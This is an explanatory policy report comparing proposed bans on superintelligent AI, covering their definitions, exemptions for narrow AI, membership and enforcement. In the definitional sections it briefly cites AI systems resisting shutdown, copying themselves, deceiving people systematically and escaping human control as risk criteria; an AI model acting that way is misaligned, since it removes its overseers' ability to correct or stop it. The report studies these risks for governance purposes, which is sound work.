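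Supporters have a weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models that already exist, which is that a ban no government will sign does not prevent them either. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents, which could build support for stricter measures. This would help if the first serious incidents were small enough to recover from.

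## How do the texts define superintelligence?

The texts define superintelligence so differently that the same AI system could be legal under one and forbidden under another. A law that makes building superintelligence a crime has to define it in advance, while a treaty whose restrictions apply only once danger appears can leave the tests to its institutes.

### What the texts say

The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not define superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute defined it in the paragraph of context above the statement, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lowered the threshold to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute,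 an AI that beat everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks would be legal under the first wording and illegal under the second.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in Article II of the MIRI agreement as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (2026) instead covers any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's national security because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 with essentially this definition, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026), an article from Out-Law, a law firm's news service. Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI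 would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, but Section 3 does not require a system to have any of these abilities.

ControlAI has also publicised another wording, from Sobel's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The wording appears only in a list of subjects for a regular government report. One subject is progress towards AI that could slip out of people's control, endanger the country's security without human direction and destabilise relations between states. The list mentions AI that people describe as superintelligent only as one kind of such AI. The amendment would not ban any of these systems. ControlAI's web page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates the amendment's effect by claiming that it defines superintelligence as AI with these abilities, and that this could be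 the first definition of the term in law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill on 3 September 2026 without releasing its full text, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their two descriptions of its scope differ. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. It includes any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by undermining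 the US government. Subverting shutdown is not part of this definition, but according to the summary, developers would have to remove that ability under supervision.

The summary's wording closely resembles part of an earlier Senate bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make the government test advanced AI but would not ban it. Under that bill, a superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

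- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Sanders and Casar write "a broad range" where the earlier bill has "most", and a system with that breadth meets their definition even if it lacks the other two characteristics. Their definition therefore covers many more systems than the earlier bill's.

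### Performance, harm and proxies

With a definition based on performance, testers can give people and AI the same tasks, at least once the AI exists. But the definition can miss dangerous specialized AI. An AI that could break into any network and design new viruses would be legal under the Future of Life Institute's wording if people were still better at enough other things. A company could even leave a few harmless gaps in a model's abilities to avoid the ban.

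A lower threshold could cover models that already exist. The Sanders–Casar summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Today's leading models at least match an average person at programming, mathematics, translation and many kinds of writing, so they would count as superintelligence under a literal reading. The bill's proposed agency would then have to supervise their destruction, which most supporters of a ban on superintelligence probably do not intend.

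A definition based on harm would not cover a brilliant but harmless system. But an AI's ability to do harm depends partly on its surroundings, so a model could become a superintelligence under this definition without anyone changing it. For example, a model that could not defeat the British army this year might be able to do so later, if the army came to rely on software that the model could hack.

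Section 3 of the British bill also does not require an AI to be more intelligent than a person. GPT-6 Astra might qualify if its hacking ability let it disable the networks of the police or intelligence services, and an autonomous weapon designed to defeat an army might qualify too. MIRI's definition avoids this by requiring both superhuman cognition and a much greater harm, but that makes it harder to prove that a particular system qualifies.

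In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a lawyer who goes by Katalina criticises proposals that define the banned AI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulation has to work before the harm happens and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. This criticism applies slightly less to MIRI's definition because it concerns what an AI could do, not what it has done. But no safe test could confirm that an AI was able to destroy humanity, so the definition would be almost useless on its own.

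The remaining approach is to regulate something that is easier to measure and tends to accompany the danger. For AI, this proxy is usually training computation. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits prevent disputes over what words mean. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Hawley and Blumenthal also use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which AI systems are "advanced" enough to need testing.

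A limit on computation would cover a system that only forecasts the weather, if training it took enough computation, but not a dangerous system that needed very little.

### Banning something that nobody can test yet

MIRI and ControlAI both apply most of their enforceable rules to steps that come before superintelligence, because nobody can test a superintelligence until it exists, and by then it may be too late.

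Article I of the MIRI agreement forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. Under Article II, if developers break the agreement's training limits without authorisation, governments must presume that they were trying to build superintelligence.

Suppose a company secretly trains a translation model with twice the permitted computation. Inspectors would only have to prove how much computation the company used and that it had no permission. The company could not defend itself by showing that the model only translates, because the clause makes no exception for innocent purposes. This is harsh on honest mistakes, but without such a rule, a company that was trying to build superintelligence could keep training while experts argued about its intentions.

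Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They made it broad because banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence.

The British bill restricts what ControlAI calls "precursors" to superintelligence. One is computing capacity, which the government would monitor. Another is automated AI research, which the bill would prohibit. The bill also lists four precursor skills:

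- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into doing serious harm;
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire staff, equipment or other resources;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

An AI has one of these skills only if it can act independently, meaning that people make at most a token contribution, or only provide resources and follow the AI's instructions.

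Anyone who deliberately made an AI materially better at one of these skills would commit the offence of facilitating superintelligence. A developer who did so by accident could be guilty of recklessness. The court would presume that the risk of superintelligence had been substantial, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped.

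The British rule is more closely related to the danger than a limit on computation is, but it is less exact. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful, and experts may disagree. Ministers could set numerical thresholds, but these would not be conclusive evidence.

The list of skills would also affect ordinary businesses. Security companies break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. A company that trained an AI to do this without human help would be improving a precursor skill, and its good intentions would be no defence. An AI that ran an online shop and reinvested the profits might have the financial skill.

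### Would the texts ban an AI mathematician?

An AI could prove famous theorems better than any mathematician but be unable to run a business, because it cannot negotiate, manage staff or change its plans when something goes wrong.

| Text | Is this AI a superintelligence? | Could the text still prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No, because people are better at many cognitive tasks | No |
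| MIRI agreement | No, because it could not destroy humanity | Yes, if training it would break the limits |
| British bill | No, because it could not defeat the authorities | Only if training improved a precursor skill, or if it automated AI research |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Probably not, because mathematics is one domain | Perhaps temporarily, under the bill's pause on advanced AI |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, because it lacks breadth and autonomy | No, but a large model would need government testing before release |

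The Sanders–Casar summary leaves the most doubt about whether an AI limited to mathematics would count as superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that number theory, geometry and logic make up "a broad range" because they involve very different tasks. The AI would also count if a developer could easily give it wider abilities, which is more likely if it began as a general-purpose model.

The MIRI agreement's limits on training would be the same whether or not the AI could run a business, although the agreement's technical body could authorise exceptions for safe uses. The British proposal does not list mathematics as a precursor skill. But ministers would have to regulate other abilities likely to improve the listed skills, and mathematical ability might help an AI break encryption.

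### Is superintelligence too vague to ban?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave the most developed version of this objection in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The podcast host Liron Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a ban needs a statute, a statute needs a definition, and any definition would prohibit things that people want.

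Ball's example was a more capable version of the AI mathematician. It would have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, made a century's progress in some sciences within a decade or less, and sped up AI research, and it would be better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. Ball feared that in practice lawmakers would just pick a future model to ban, allowing GPT-6 but forbidding GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

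Ball is largely right about what the drafts would do. The Sanders–Casar summary would clearly cover this system. The British bill would prohibit it if it did AI research with enough autonomy, and the MIRI agreement's limits would probably prevent anyone from training it. Only the *Statement on Superintelligence* might allow it, if people remained better at enough other tasks. Scher and colleagues would want to stop an AI that accelerated AI research, however useful it was. Ball disagrees with them about how dangerous the system would be, which a clearer definition would not settle.

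According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Tegmark had already answered that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour restrictions are far easier to implement. The comparison justifies signing a petition before the details are settled, but lawmakers eventually had to choose an age below which child labour laws would apply.

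In the debate, Tegmark went further and said that the law did not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems would not cause unacceptable harm, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its side effects. Drug regulators don't need a separate ban for every possible birth defect. Ball pointed out that Tegmark's proposal would be a licensing system, not a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes it similarly in a comment that Hardin quotes, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

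Ball also doubted that companies could supply the evidence. Aviation regulators check a plane's parts and the manufacturer's procedures against detailed standards, rather than asking for proof that the plane will never crash. A general AI system has so many uses that its regulator would need very wide powers, and established industries could use those powers to block competition from AI.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that laws often regulate a measurable proxy. Katalina cites nuclear inspectors, who treat 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity. Criminal courts manage with vaguer concepts, such as the difference between murder and manslaughter, but society can survive a wrong verdict. Katalina wants thresholds for AI as precise as the nuclear ones and suggests, only as examples, the abilities to copy itself, acquire resources and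 deceive people systematically. These resemble the British bill's precursor skills, but nobody can yet measure them as reliably as kilograms of plutonium.

Computation is easier to measure, but Katalina warns that company lawyers would find ways to obey a computation limit while defeating its purpose, as multinationals do with tax law. Plutonium is also a better proxy than computation because physics limits how far better engineering can reduce the amount a bomb needs. Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed for superintelligence, and the amount needed for any given ability falls every year. Drafters can therefore write a clear limit, but they have to guess where to set it and keep revising it.

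## Which AI would stay legal?

Most of the proposals would let people keep using existing AI models. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty is the main exception, because it would ban possession and use of any model above its limit. The other plans mainly restrict new general models, and would also allow small training runs, AI for a single application and, in some cases, projects under international supervision.

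### Existing models and small training runs

Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues see this partly as a reward for joining, since a member could keep using its chips as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The earlier draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explicitly allows only member states to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.

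Existing models would gradually go out of date. Developers could update them with limited further training, or train replacements below the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. They could also connect a model to better search tools, which would not change its parameters.

This exemption depends on existing models being safe to run, and the most capable ones may no longer be. A treaty signed now might have to restrict the use of those models as well.

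Anyone could train a new model without approval using up to 10²² FLOP and up to 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 would match roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

Some important scientific tools take so little computation to train that they would stay legal. According to Aguirre, Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold needed a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. This would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under four hours. A model trained with almost 50 times as much computation would still need no special permission.

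### Larger models for a single application

Article IV(4) of the MIRI agreement lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could take two forms:

- The developer could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the technical body would presume that it should approve the run.

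The United States and China could each veto an exemption. The clause sets no upper limit on the size of an authorised run and does not define "medical technology". Runs above 10²² FLOP could still use only approved methods, so a hospital that invented a better way to train its model might have to wait for the technical body to approve the method.

The first paragraph of Article VIII, which covers research, leaves work on specific applications unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels". The second permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

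The second wording is narrower because it omits "toward ASI levels". Suppose researchers find a method that helps a medical model interpret scans and also makes it slightly better at general reasoning. The first wording would probably leave their work unrestricted, but the second would not clearly protect it.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

Aguirre draws the boundary differently in *Keep the Future Human*, treating AGI as the combination of three properties:

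- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long or complex tasks without much supervision.
- **Generality:** it can do many kinds of tasks, including some that its developers did not train it for, and learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, at a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre argues that AI that is autonomous, general and expert all at once could replace people entirely, and that it creates the most acute risks. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these traits and stays under human control. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold is extremely good at its task but does little else. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general, but neither autonomous nor expert.

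Regulation would become stricter as a system acquired more of these properties:

| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
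| Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the AI is running. The second cap, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s, is meant to stop AI from working too fast for people to supervise. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would have needed about this rate to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person. More efficient models could work faster without exceeding the cap. Countries could lower both caps as methods improved, or raise them if they agreed it was safe.

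Aguirre would count all the computation behind a model. If a developer trained a small model on the output of a larger one, the total would include the training of both. This would prevent developers from hiding a large project behind a small final model. But it would also outlaw a modest diagnostic tool derived from a general model above the cap.

The plan would also make developers of AI with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Everyone responsible for the system would share this liability, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

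A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. A developer could also qualify with a credible estimate that the system used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

Aguirre hopes companies would then decide not to build full AGI until they could make it safe. Legislators could pass such rules without waiting for a treaty or detailed technical standards. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a global catastrophe. Aguirre therefore also wants courts to be able to stop dangerous projects and regulators to license advanced systems.

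When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, AI models still lagged in autonomy. Companies now sell general AI agents that complete long software tasks with little supervision and match experts in several fields. The best of these probably have all three properties by Aguirre's definitions. They could stay legal below the caps only if they met the strictest safety requirements. A rule that favours tool AI would therefore affect many more products now than in early 2025.

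### A single laboratory for advanced AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one institution in the world should develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block all other training runs above a threshold, tentatively set at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal avoids relying on audits of finished models because a model might become dangerous during training.

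MAGIC would start with narrow scientific tools, such as ones that look for cancer treatments, and share the discoveries with all its members. If its systems were safe enough, it would move on to general models no more capable than existing ones, and make them more powerful only after proving them safe. The laboratory would be isolated from the internet, and researchers who leaked its secrets could go to prison. *Taking control* pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on computation so that its researchers could study how to control powerful AI without having to race anyone.

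Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. One laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. A network of fewer than ten laboratories would allow more variety but would be harder to secure. Letting many countries take part could make secrets harder to keep. Even safety research might be risky to publish, since a method for getting more capability from a small, controllable model could make the largest models more powerful. The proposal does not address how to persuade governments to accept it.

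The proposal says narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected. But its moratorium is based on a computation threshold, and it does not explain how an outside developer could get permission for a narrow system above that threshold.

The MIRI researchers reject building superintelligence through a joint project now, because no international body knows how to align it either. But they include a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting their restrictions. MAGIC would also stop if it could not prove its models safe, so the two plans differ mainly in whether a shared laboratory should start work on general AI before alignment is a mature science.

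### Can regulators tell narrow AI from general AI?

Narrow tools have a safety advantage. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on experience in policing, explains that they are easier to check because they have limited tasks, defined data and measurable results, and recommends that public agencies choose them where possible. It also predicts that agencies will often have no workable narrow option, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much.

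Many useful systems are partly general. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed computation budget might spend half on general training and half on a narrower set of skills. He notes that self-driving cars, which seem like a narrow application, need extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. An exemption for self-driving could therefore allow a model with considerable general ability.

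Someone could also broaden a narrow model later by training it further. Suppose the technical body lets a company use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a medical model, first on general text and then on medical data. Anyone who obtained the weights could train it on programming with up to 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the original computation, without reporting it. This might bring out abilities that the model had gained from the general text, though it would do little for a model trained only on X-rays.

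Connecting several tools could have a similar effect without any training. An AI agent that can use a protein model, a chemistry program and a laboratory robot can do far more than any of them alone. Aguirre favours such combinations if people can understand and control them, even though the result might be general and highly capable. The training limits in the MIRI agreement would not cover connecting tools. The agreement's list of restricted research mentions methods of training general AI but not methods of using it, although the commentary says the ban must include better algorithms for inference.

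Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to separate. Improving one tends to improve the others, and it may be difficult to build a capable general model that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers could try limiting a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what actions to take. Narrow AI can also be dangerous, and Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it could only answer questions.

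Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators developed many of their methods for AI with a specific task. They think the same rules suit general-purpose AI poorly because people can adapt it to so many uses. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a society that lets narrow AI affect the public autonomously but requires AGI to get people's consent. In that society, the boundary is "always a judgement call", but most people think the judgements are worth making.

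Such judgements are harder when companies have a strong reason to mislead the regulator. Under the MIRI agreement, a company could escape the training ceiling by presenting a general model as a medical assistant. Article VIII gives "scientific discovery" as an example of a specific application, but that could describe a model that does research in every field, including AI.

Inspectors could partly guard against this by examining the code and data before training. They could ask why a model for reading medical scans needed a huge collection of computer programs. The company might answer, perhaps correctly, that training on programs improves the model's reasoning. A cautious regulator could refuse all specialized models that include general training, but patients would then lose any benefits that depended on that training.

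### What would people give up?

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, some people argue that limiting AI progress could delay advances in medicine, climate science and productivity, and that these delays could destabilise societies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to estimate what people now alive would lose without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

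Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it now increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also includes only people already alive. Someone who cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent could reach a very different answer. Bostrom leaves that question for later work.

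This first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but most of the proposals would allow it eventually. Bostrom therefore also models a delay during which safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, but it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. If the risk is extreme and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which the MIRI agreement would prevent.

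In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky replies that "now or never" is a false choice. He would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but expects a rushed attempt to kill the same sick people it was meant to save. Gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI could continue during a ban. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, though nobody has yet revived a person from a preserved brain.

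Much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts the risk above even Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent. Narrow medical AI is a less convincing substitute for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, because even if it added 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom's threshold would fall only to 96 per cent.

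Other supporters of a ban also want useful AI to continue. Hardin quotes Johnnie Moore's call for the rapid development of powerful tools to cure diseases. Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" and cites Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind. Webb guessed that refining models the size of GPT-4, without building larger ones, could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

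These arguments are strongest for existing uses of AI, most of which could continue under the MIRI agreement and Aguirre's plan. They are weaker for discoveries that would need a better general model, because nobody can list those in advance. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits after a careful delay. That is plausible for a delay of a few years, but less so for one of 20 years, during which about 1.2 billion people, roughly 15 per cent of the world's population, would die at the present rate.

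## Which countries must join, and in what order?

To be useful, a ban would need the United States and China from the start, but most other countries could join later. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty could legally enter into force between any two countries, such as Norway and Barbados, but it would hardly slow AI development until the leading powers joined. Barten's conditional treaty and the MIRI agreement would both need the United States and China from the start.

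The United States and China could also press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect a coalition led by both to attract nearly all other states. In an essay on countries that refuse to join, their team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology.

### How much time would a partial halt buy?

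MIRI estimated in 2025 that an American halt alone would gain about six months and a joint halt perhaps two years. The six-month figure is close to the average gap measured by Epoch AI, although that gap has varied between 4 and 14 months.

Reports from late 2026 differ on the current gap between American and Chinese AI. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. In December, Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, described a much larger gap in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?"). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

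The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding harder reasoning problems and more realistic software and research tasks. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the older version. Qi thinks the new tests may show a weakness that earlier ones did not.

An 18-point difference does not translate directly into months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Six months may therefore be a slightly low estimate of the gap now, but not by enough to make an American halt effective on its own.

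If China caught up to the level at which American companies had stopped, it would still not have superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Chinese companies would also have to do this without new American models to learn from. The two-year figure is harder to check because it depends on what other countries would do after a joint halt. They might, for example, hire researchers who had lost their jobs in the United States and China.

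### A council of two

An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the MIRI agreement. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections, and appoint the Director-General of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Both countries would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. The Council could invite other countries to its debates and show them sensitive information, but those countries would not have a vote.

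Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can change quickly. They compare the Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards but has 35 members.

Other governments would have several reasons to object. The two Council members could agree to amend the treaty, and the amendment would bind everyone. The MIRI commentary describes amendments as needing substantial support from the parties, but Article XIV requires only the Council's consent. Other members could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and could attend a review conference every three years. In return for their lack of power, they would not have to fund the technical body's regular budget, which the Council's members would pay.

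Scher and colleagues accept that countries with large economies or armed forces, including the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join only if it serves their interests. Their proposal leaves the final membership of the treaty's own Council to negotiation. A larger Council would be more representative but less able to act, because every member would have a veto. If each member independently supported nine out of ten justified inspections, a Council of two would approve 81 per cent of them (0.9²), but a Council of seven would approve only about 48 per cent (0.9⁷). Majority voting would avoid this problem, but the United States and China would probably refuse to let other countries outvote them on their own security.

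Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China regards it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling this arrangement on Taiwan's relationship to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared that it will follow the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar declaration could open its chip factories to inspection.

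The arrangement would also have to cover trade. Members of the MIRI agreement would normally refuse to sell chip-making equipment to non-parties, and Taiwan would formally be a non-party. Even if the other governments treated Taiwan as a member, each sale would need the Council's consent, so China could stop Taiwanese factories from buying new machines.

Smaller countries may dislike two powers deciding what AI everyone else can have. At a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The MIRI team's offer of access to the coalition's computing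 clusters might appeal to smaller countries if they had some say in the rules.

### Great powers, national laws or transparency first?

The main text of the MIRI agreement starts with a deal between the United States and China, which would then bring in other countries. This order would restrict the leading developers as soon as the agreement took effect, but it could not take effect until both governments were ready.

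ControlAI wants individual countries to pass their own laws first, and then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. Its campaign tries to inform everyone who influences the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and to persuade them to take a position. Supporters can start in any democracy without waiting for the great powers. But a British ban would not stop an American company from training a model in the United States, and a campaign designed for democracies has no obvious way to change policy in China.

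National laws could have some influence abroad if large markets acted together. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls on every country to license AI systems, halt recursive self-improvement, and exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Losing European customers would matter to most American AI companies, but much less to a military laboratory that never intended to sell its model.

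An appendix to the MIRI agreement describes a more gradual route, in which the United States and China build trust before accepting any limits. Its six stages are:

1. **Laying the foundation.** The two heads of state issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including being the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
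2. **More transparency.** Officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs. Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.
3. **Commitments and trials.** The two countries lead negotiations on the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
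4. **The full agreement.** The limits take effect.
5. **Preparing for superintelligence.** Researchers work on alignment, while governments deal with problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. **Safe development.** The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. They include it partly because arms control has often developed in stages.

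The appendix gives no dates, and developers could keep training larger models until the fourth stage. The computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If the first three stages took three years, it would fall 27-fold, and negotiators would have to set much lower limits than those in the 2025 draft.

Governments could combine these routes. Scher and colleagues list steps governments could take immediately, including setting up a hotline between American and Chinese officials, keeping better records of where AI chips are, and deciding not to build secret data centres. These steps don't require a treaty, but they would all make a later one easier to verify.

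### Countries that stay outside

Even one country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose by building superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also describes less direct dangers. Companies in member states could secretly move research abroad, and a few experienced scientists could greatly strengthen a foreign project. Companies outside the agreement could offer cheaper or more capable AI, which would encourage companies inside it to lobby their governments to leave. Small countries might stay out because monitoring would cost them too much.

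Under the proposal, the coalition would first try to attract members by letting them use its computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Richer countries would also give poorer ones technical help and share the costs of monitoring. If a government still refused to join, members would ban imports of its AI services and impose trade sanctions and visa restrictions. Researchers from member states who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

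The main restriction would be that parties refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making machines to non-parties. Article VI would also require the technical body's authorisation for sales of other advanced chips. A country without its own chip factories could not replace its chips as they wore out or became obsolete.

Better training methods could cancel out this loss. Suppose a country outside the agreement loses a fifth of its working chips each year. After five years it has about a third of its original computing capacity left (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But if its researchers also reduce the computation needed to train a given model by a fifth each year, it can still train the same models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed fell much faster than this worldwide, although a single isolated country would probably make slower progress. Refusing to sell chips would therefore work best against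 countries that started with very few.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a ban on superintelligence to have at least as many parties as the NPT, which has 191. Even that might not be enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them despite severe sanctions. The world has survived these exceptions, but the MIRI team thinks it could not survive a single exception to a ban on superintelligence.

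### When a member cheats

Article XI would give governments a fast way to settle disputes. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If its answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could take the matter to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection.

If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement calls "Protective Actions". The United States and China could apparently each block a finding against itself, as with challenge inspections.

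Under Article XII, any member could take protective action without waiting for the Council if it had credible evidence that a state or group was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to. The target could be a member or a non-party. Permitted measures would include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that support it.

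The article sets several limits on such attacks:

- Outside emergencies, governments would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to minimise harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker could not use the threat as a pretext to overthrow a government, take resources or annex territory.
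- The attacker would have to state publicly, as soon as security allowed, what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

Members would agree not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The Council would review each attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could probably veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

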